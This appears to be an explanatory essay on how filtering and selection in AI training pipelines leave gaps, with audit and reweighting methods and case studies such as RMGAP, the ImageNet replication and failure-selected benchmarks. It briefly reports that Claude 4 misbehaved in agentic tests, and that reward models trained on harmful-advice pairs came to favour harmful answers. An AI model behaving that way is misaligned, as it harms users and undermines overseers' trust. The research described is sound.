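In an early and fairly encouraging case, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and often follow instructions in other languages, although its human data was almost all in English and included very little code. When they asked in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. But InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and its answer to the published code question was not quite right. The researchers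 chose prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred.

These cases were rare in the labels but not absent, and GPT-3 had already learned from a broad range of internet text. Annotators probably only had to teach it to answer requests. This behaviour carried over between languages better than one might have expected from the data.

OpenAI also tested whether the model suited people who had not labelled its training data. These outside annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators. The researchers also divided annotators into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of annotators in the training groups and 69.6% accurate for the excluded group. Annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little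 room to do better. But the outside annotators came from the same vendors as the training annotators, so the result is limited evidence about users with different backgrounds.

Some gaps in the training data showed in InstructGPT's answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few questions with false premises. The model also hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, but they attribute this partly to instructions that told annotators to reward humility.

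### RMGAP and differing preferences

A reward model that has learned what most annotators like may fail to adjust its scores when a user asks for something else. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer was then paired with a new prompt, written to make that answer the best of the four. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition and another is a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item.

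Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and chatbots acting as judges. The table compares three of them with random guessing.

| | Picks the better of two | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained with DPO | 55.38% | 31.07% | 58.76% |
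| Guessing | 50% | 25% | Under 1% |

Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that gained so much from human-guided cleaning of its data, still picked the wrong answer about half the time when choosing among four. Users had stated what they wanted in the prompt, so the model didn't have to guess their tastes. The much larger Qwen model did no better, and rewording the request usually changed its ranking.

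It is less clear that missing labels are the reason, because Zhou and Li compared finished models and didn't vary their training data. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so some "correct" choices may be debatable. All the prompts are in English. The benchmark tests only the reward model, and good scores don't always lead to a better chatbot.

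### Experiments that vary the training data

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested the effect of coverage by varying it and keeping the rest the same. From one pool of correct puzzle solutions, they chose either solutions that took many different routes to the answer or the same number that took similar routes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo3-7B, on one set or the other and then with reinforcement learning on graded attempts, using the same puzzles in both conditions.

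The model trained on varied routes solved 16.9 percentage points more puzzles within eight attempts than the model trained on similar ones, across 321 kinds of puzzle missing from the solutions. These puzzles did appear in the practice stage, so they weren't new to the finished model. The advantage also held on puzzles harder than any in either stage. Over the whole test, the model trained on varied routes solved 1,133 questions that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. Each condition was run once, and the similar solutions came from one dense cluster, which is a narrower choice than a lab would normally make.

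In related experiments, the researchers varied the number of models that wrote the solutions and the number of puzzle types. Using twelve models instead of one to write the solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a different set of puzzles by about 18 points. Increasing the number of puzzle types from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when twelve models were already writing solutions. A list of topics in the data would show the increase in puzzle types but not the increase in models. Some of the added models may have been better at writing solutions, but choosing varied solutions from a single model also raised scores by 3 to 6 points over ten maths tests.

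A likely reason is that varied examples give a model more ways to start on a problem. GRPO can learn from problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Before the practice stage, these made up 54.7% of a small set of problems for a model trained on varied maths solutions and 46.9% for the model trained on less varied ones, although the first model's average accuracy was slightly lower.

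Narrow training can also damage other skills. *Vero* (2026), a project on models that reason about images, trained models on one category of task at a time and tested them on six. One model's score on captioning and instruction following fell by 15.8 to 35.5 points when it was trained on any other category. In a few cases, training on one category improved another. For example, training on spatial tasks raised science and maths scores by 3.5 points on one model and 6.6 on another. Training on a mix of all the categories removed the losses. A required answer format caused part of the damage, so the missing tasks weren't the only cause.

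Wide generalisation helps only if the labels are good. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 artificial pairs in which the preferred answer gave harmful advice on subjects such as medicine, money and home repairs. The reward models then also favoured harmful answers to general questions unrelated to those subjects, while models trained on harmless pairs did not. The general test used only eight questions, but a batch of bad labels in one part of the data could plausibly do damage where nobody would look for it.

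### What broad pretraining can fill in

Post-training data can be narrow because pretraining covers so much. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) works out when this coverage is enough. If a model gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, a developer who samples about 1,000 answers and can recognise the good one has a decent chance of finding it. If the probability is one in a billion, finding the answer by sampling is impractical. The paper measures the share of answers in the pretraining data to which the model assigns a probability at least N times too low, and proves that this share roughly determines how often choosing the best of N answers will fail.

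Average prediction loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can improve even as rare good answers become less likely, because the model is getting better at predicting typical text. This happened during training in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph puzzle. They also assume that the pretraining data contain good answers, and they see little hope for a task when the data have none.

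A small amount of pretraining data from a context may be enough for a model to apply its skills there. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled how often a context appeared in pretraining. Practice on graded attempts didn't transfer skills to contexts that were almost absent from pretraining, but it did so reliably once a context made up more than about 1% of the data. That threshold is specific to the experiment, and real pretraining sets don't come with a list of contexts to check.

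When post-training data don't cover a situation, a model may fall back on unwanted behaviour learned in pretraining. Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 misbehaved in tests where it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own with tools. It concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, rather than faults in those data or bad habits spread by other training. Nearly all the safety data were ordinary chats with no tool use. These had been enough when people mainly chatted with Claude, but in the agent tests the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

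Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from a set of examples. In another experiment, Anthropic put models through an extra stage of training, using a different written specification of values for each, and then taught them all the same preferences about cheese. The models then showed different preferences about art, transport and politics, each in line with its own specification. This is the same problem as in the zinc and magnesium case, except that the developer chose which rule the model would learn. Anthropic reports that the method also helped simple chat examples improve behaviour in agent tests.

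OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a reason not to rely on this. It trained one version of a model on documents that portrayed AI as well behaved and another on documents that portrayed it as badly behaved. The two versions differed on questions close to the documents but did about equally well on chat tests. On agent tests, neither differed from a model without this training. The two companies used different documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other outright, but on this evidence I would not expect a lab to be able to skip examples of agent work.

 

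### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described in November 2026 a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Labels explain part of this gap. A program that checks a proof or runs a test works equally well on answers unlike any it has checked before, so optimisation can change the model's answers a great deal while the grading stays reliable. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, a reward model or a judge with a rubric gives the score, and both become less reliable as the answers change.

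The medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, from the section on rubrics, indicates the size of this effect. The model without dropout was earning about 98% of the available reward on the training questions. On medical questions from outside the training set, the training judge's score for this model climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined.

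The mix of training tasks also matters. In the *Vero* experiments, training on other categories hurt captioning and instruction following, and adding examples of these, along with clearer instructions, recovered the lost performance. A lab that buys mostly checkable tasks could widen the gap between those tasks and open-ended ones in the same way. But a shortage of open-ended prompts can't fully explain the gap, since open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half of customers' use in InstructGPT's data.

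Other causes have little to do with labels. People disagree about what makes a good essay, which limits how high any score can go. Progress on open-ended work is also harder to measure, so some of it may go unnoticed. Mistakes can take longer to find too, since a business plan may take a year to prove wrong, while a program fails its tests in seconds. A lab could estimate how much the grading contributes by training two copies of a model on the same maths problems, grading one with a program that checks the answers and the other with a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Since the training problems would be the same, any difference in how the copies perform on new problems would come from the feedback.

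## Auditing a pipeline and repairing its gaps

A finished training set contains only the items that survived, so a lab that wants to find its gaps has to look at what it threw out. An audit can go in this order:

1. Record every rejection with its reason, and store the rejected item.
2. Compare how often different kinds of case survive each step.
3. Have people re-label a random sample of the rejected items.
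4. Test the trained model on data gathered in another way.

### Logging rejections and comparing survival

Each log entry should name the rule or person that removed the item. A reason such as "longer than 1,000 tokens" identifies a rule that the lab can change, whereas "low quality" is too vague to act on. Before the first step of the pipeline, the lab should also record what kind of case each item is, because otherwise it will know this only for the items that were kept.

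The log has to start before prompts are assigned to annotators. In the five-step example from the first section, 832 of the 1,000 rare cases were lost. Of these, 510 were prompts that never got an annotator or never got an answer, so a log that began at review would miss most of the loss.

The lab should then compare survival rates, which show losses more clearly than the mix of cases does. At the review step in that example, the rare share fell by only about a percentage point, but reviewers kept just 343 of 490 rare items. At the 90% rate for common items, they would have kept about 441, give or take 13. The difference is harder to see in small batches. With ten rare items and a true survival rate of 90%, about 7% of batches would still lose three or more, so the lab needs to combine the counts from many batches.

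A lower survival rate doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, because annotators may make more mistakes on unusual cases. Somebody has to look at the rejected items again to find out.

### Re-labelling a sample of rejections

The people who re-label items should not know what the pipeline decided, since Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed that a suggested answer strongly sways reviewers. Mixing in some accepted items keeps them from guessing those decisions. They should also come from outside the original review team, or they may repeat its mistakes.

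Suppose they check 300 rejected items and find that every rejection was justified. If a share p of all rejections were mistaken, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 5% when p is 1%. The lab can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its rejections were mistaken. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

This limit applies to the average across all rejections. In the five-step example, the last three steps removed 2,298 answered items, of which 322 were rare. A random sample of 300 removed items would include about 42 rare ones, and finding no mistakes among those 42 shows only that the mistake rate for rare items is below about 7%. A lab that cares about a particular kind of item should sample it separately.

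Even 1% can be a lot when a filter is strict. If a filter rejects 990,000 of a million items and 1% of those rejections are mistakes, it discards 9,900 sound items, almost as many as it keeps. The 1% limit holds only if the new reviewers catch every mistaken rejection. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 2%.

Published audits mostly check the items that a pipeline kept. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), for example, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken. OpenAI checked the tasks using AI agents under human supervision and a separate group of human annotators. This kind of audit does not find good tasks that were removed. One of the few public audits of rejected items is Dodge and colleagues' study of the pages that C4's word-list filter removed.

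### Reweighting the survivors

Once a lab knows the survival rates, it can partly undo the selection by giving more weight to the kinds of case that survived less often. Inverse-probability weighting gives each item the weight

1 / inclusion probability

In the selection formula, the pipeline multiplied each kind of case by its inclusion probability, and the weight divides by the same number. Applied to the five-step example, this restores the original mix:

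| | Candidates | Survivors | Inclusion probability | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 9,000 | 5,314 | 0.590 | 1.69 | 9,000 |
| Rare cases | 1,000 | 168 | 0.168 | 5.95 | 1,000 |

The weighted totals look like 10,000 items, but the lab still has only 5,482. For estimating an average, such as the model's error rate, they are worth even fewer, because a small number of heavily weighted items now have a large influence on the result. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of equally weighted items as

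(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / (5,314 × 1.69² + 168 × 5.95²), or about 4,720 with unrounded weights. Restoring the mix therefore loses about 14% of the information in the surviving items. For a question about rare cases alone, the lab still has 168 items.

Weighting loses much more information when very few items survive. If the pipeline had kept only 1% of the rare cases, ten would remain, each with a weight of 100. The weighted shares would still be 90% and 10%, but the whole set would carry only as much information as about 870 equally weighted items. One unusual example among those ten could noticeably change the result.

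In training, the weight multiplies an example's contribution to the loss, so each rare example counts about three and a half times as much as a common one. This is similar to repeating the rare examples in the training data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, new comparisons improved reward models but repeating old ones didn't. They repeated all their comparisons, not just rare ones, but the result suggests that weights are a weak substitute for new data.

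Weights can also correct skewed labels if the lab knows the acceptance rate for each label. In the earlier example, where reviewers accepted 90% of definite answers and 60% of inconclusive ones, weights of 1.11 and 1.67 restore equal shares. The lab needs the re-labelled sample to calculate these weights, because it has to know which of the rejected questions really were inconclusive.

### Cases with no survivors

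Reweighting cannot restore a kind of case that the pipeline removed completely. Its inclusion probability is zero, so its weight would be 1/0, and the dataset has no such items to apply it to. The coverage bound in the previous section fails for the same reason.

Before ordering new data, the lab should check what it has stored. In the five-step example, 322 of the lost rare items already had answers when the pipeline dropped them. If a third of those were sound, restoring them would raise the number of rare items from 168 to about 275. Unlike weighting, this would add new examples. The lab could also send the 510 unanswered prompts to annotators again.

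Collecting new examples fills a gap only if the lab first changes the step that caused it. If a length rule deleted every question with a laboratory report attached, it will also delete the next 500 such questions. Fixing the steps also saves money when some rare cases survive. If rare items survived as often as common ones, the lab would need about 1,690 rare candidates, instead of about 5,950, to finish with 1,000.

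### Why a test set from the same pipeline hides the gaps

Developers often set aside a random part of a dataset for testing. The test results show whether the model has memorised its training examples, but the test set has the same gaps as the training set.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of common cases and 50% of rare ones. It would score about 93.6% when tested on a random tenth of the examples that survived filtering, where 3.1% of cases are rare. In use, where 10% of cases are rare, it would be right 90.5% of the time. The test understates the error rate by about three percentage points, and the average obscures most of the weakness on rare cases. If the pipeline removed all the rare cases, the model would score 95% however badly it handled them.

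Skewed labels are harder to notice. If reviewers favoured definite answers, the test's answer key has the same bias, so a model that has learned to claim certainty scores higher than a more careful one.

An independent test should therefore use different sources, different annotators and none of the pipeline's filters. The random sample reserved in the sampling plan is a good start if outside experts answer the questions. But a new test has its own selection effects, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a gap. Researchers who tried to rebuild a well-known set of photographs found that such a comparison can be misleading.

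### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. Many worried that developers had adjusted their programs to its test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

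The researchers took new photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, from about the same years. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 images and picked out those that showed a named object, such as a throne. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. The researchers then chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

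Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss the researchers compared to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the programs hardly changed, and the more accurate ones lost slightly less. If years of adjustment to the old test had caused the drop, the newest programs should have lost the most.

Recht and colleagues suspected the step at which people chose the images, so they built two more test sets from the same candidates. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

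| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those picked by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently picked | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on the rule, although every set contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source. A developer who saw only the last set would have concluded that the programs had no trouble with new images.

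The drop on the matched set remained puzzling because workers had picked its images about as often as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of it to chance in the workers' votes. They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and looks for fair coins that match the rigged ones. About one in a thousand fair coins will match by landing heads all ten times, but each still has an even chance of landing tails on the next flip.

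The original photographs had similarly passed a strict selection already, while the new candidates had not and were generally harder to recognise. When nine of ten workers picked a new image, chance was more likely to have raised its score than that of an original with the same score. The matched new images therefore had the same scores as the originals but were harder to recognise on average.

In a simplified model of this process, the matched set is a mixture. If n workers see each image, the share that has the intended distribution is

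n / (n + α + β)

and the rest is no easier than the unselected candidates. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. With α and β both at 2, ten workers give a set that is 71% as intended, and 40 workers raise this to 91%. No finite number of workers removes the bias completely.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 workers, who picked 85.2% of the original images on average but only 80.7% of the new ones. In the first study, workers had picked 71% of the original images and 73% of the new ones. Because Engstrom and colleagues had changed some details, such as how they screened workers, they also reanalysed the first study's votes. When they matched images using five votes each instead of ten, the accuracy gap widened from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

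Reweighting the new images by their measured selection frequencies cut the 11.7-point drop to 5.7 points. This correction was incomplete because frequencies measured from even 40 votes contain some random error. Using a statistical model of that error, the researchers estimated the remaining drop at 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. A different method gave 4.6 points. Selection therefore explains most of the original drop, but probably not all.

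If a lab keeps training items that three reviewers scored highly, some of them will have scored well by chance, so an audit that reuses those scores will overstate the set's quality. Weights based on noisy scores will also undercorrect for selection bias. The lab needs new judgments that played no part in the selection.

### Tests made from questions that models got wrong

Many new tests consist of questions that models have already failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes one that Google released in November. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each built from one original prompt. A prompt could start a family only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

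The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. This matters for automation because a model that can do a task may not do it every time.

But the figures don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a question that models fail 10% of the time has an 88% chance of qualifying, while one that they fail 0.1% of the time has a 2% chance. Suppose a pool has 100 questions with the 10% failure rate and 9,900 with the 0.1% rate. The average failure rate is 0.2% in the whole pool but about 3.2% among the questions that qualify, which is 16 times as high.

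The rule could also bias comparisons between models. The five screening models included Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If many prompts qualified because that model failed them, it will tend to score lower on the test than an equally good model that wasn't used in the screening.

Kelly and colleagues also required "Shock Value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. They based their categories partly on social media posts about embarrassing mistakes. A model that occasionally copies the wrong date from an invoice might cause more trouble at work, but nobody would share a screenshot of the error. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models fail. The competition will probably add more prompts selected in the same way.

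Selecting hard questions by model failure also collects faulty ones, as explained in the section on choosing prompts. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, mostly accepted questions that the leading models of the time had failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with wrong or physically impossible reference answers. Nobody has published the error rate among the questions the organisers rejected, so it is unclear how many of these errors come from the selection rule.

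A less strict rule may help. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a question if no more than three of five models solved it, so a question could qualify even when some models agreed with the answer key. Contributors were also told not to rely on trivial misunderstandings, such as a model reading a variable called π as the number. But they could not ask for proofs, so the test doesn't cover proof writing.

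Models' answers often reveal the faulty questions. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found 107 that all twelve of its models got wrong. It prints three of them, and all three look defective. One depends on a figure that the dataset doesn't include, and in another a typing error has garbled the choice marked correct. In each case the models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. Looking for this pattern is a quick way to choose questions for review, but models can share a misconception, and no doctor checked these questions.

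### WhoSaidIt and audits guided by a model

Auditors face the same difficulty when they use a model to choose which items to check. For *WhoSaidIt*, researchers at the language-learning company Duolingo re-labelled short texts for what they reveal about the speaker, for example that the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. They had about 195,000 texts with unreliable labels and could not redo them all, so they had a model label some of them. They then picked about two texts where the model's label differed from the old one for every text where the two matched. One annotator per language re-labelled these texts without first seeing the model's labels.

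When the original annotators applied a label, they were right more than 90% of the time for eight of the nine labels. But for most labels, they missed many of the texts that should have had the label, often about half. For example, they overlooked that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably a vegetarian. The true share they missed is probably smaller, because the researchers chose texts whose original labels were in doubt.

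The paper acknowledges that this method may pull the dataset towards the way the model draws boundaries, and that the result is not an unbiased sample. Human judges made the final decisions, which limits the problem. But if the model and the original annotator make the same mistake, the text counts as an agreement and is less likely to be checked again.

An invented audit shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lab has 10,000 labels, and a model disagrees with 500 of them.

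| | Labels | Wrong labels | Checked | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model disagrees | 500 | 200 (40%) | 200 | 80 |
| Model agrees | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 100 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 390 (3.9%) | 300 | 82 (27%) |

Weighting each group's error rate by the group's real size shows that 3.9% of the labels are wrong (0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2%). The unweighted figure of 27% is far too high. Nearly half of the wrong labels are among those the model agreed with, so a lab that checked only disagreements would miss them. The estimate for that group is based on only two mistakes, so a careful lab would check more of its labels.

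*WhoSaidIt* also shows why an audit should keep the guidelines fixed. The researchers rewrote their guidelines with a model's help before re-labelling. The new version told annotators not to infer a speaker's gender from a mention of a partner, so "My wife is smart" no longer counted as evidence that the speaker is a man. Old and new gender labels agreed closely in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1). Some of the label changes corrected mistakes, and others only reflect the new rule.

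### What outsiders can check

People outside a lab can test its model on their own data, but they can't compare survival rates unless the lab publishes them. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents on six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

The survey found no information about how the developers filtered human preference data for Gemini, Gemma, Qwen or GPT-4. For Llama 3, Meta removed preference pairs with very similar answers. Elsewhere it describes deleting examples that were poor, too easy, or had too many emojis or apologies, but it is unclear whether these included preference pairs. These descriptions don't include how many items of each kind Meta removed. Claude is the only one of the six model families with published preference data, about 160,000 pairs from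 Anthropic's early work.

The best documents date from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis suggests that companies may have moved on to describing new abilities, have little new to report about human feedback, or rely more on model-written text. Commercial secrecy may be another reason.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, reports a similar decline, from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't fully comparable because the index added new questions and companies in 2025. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies scored poorly on data in all three editions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late.

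Some smaller developers still explain how they select their data. The 2026 report on ZAYA1-8B, for example, describes how its developers removed tasks that had become too easy. Outsiders can learn the rules from such reports, but seldom how many items each rule removed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A developer could comply with both laws without publishing any survival rates. A table showing how many candidates for each kind of case entered and survived each step would let outsiders see where the pipeline lost them, without revealing any prompts or answers.
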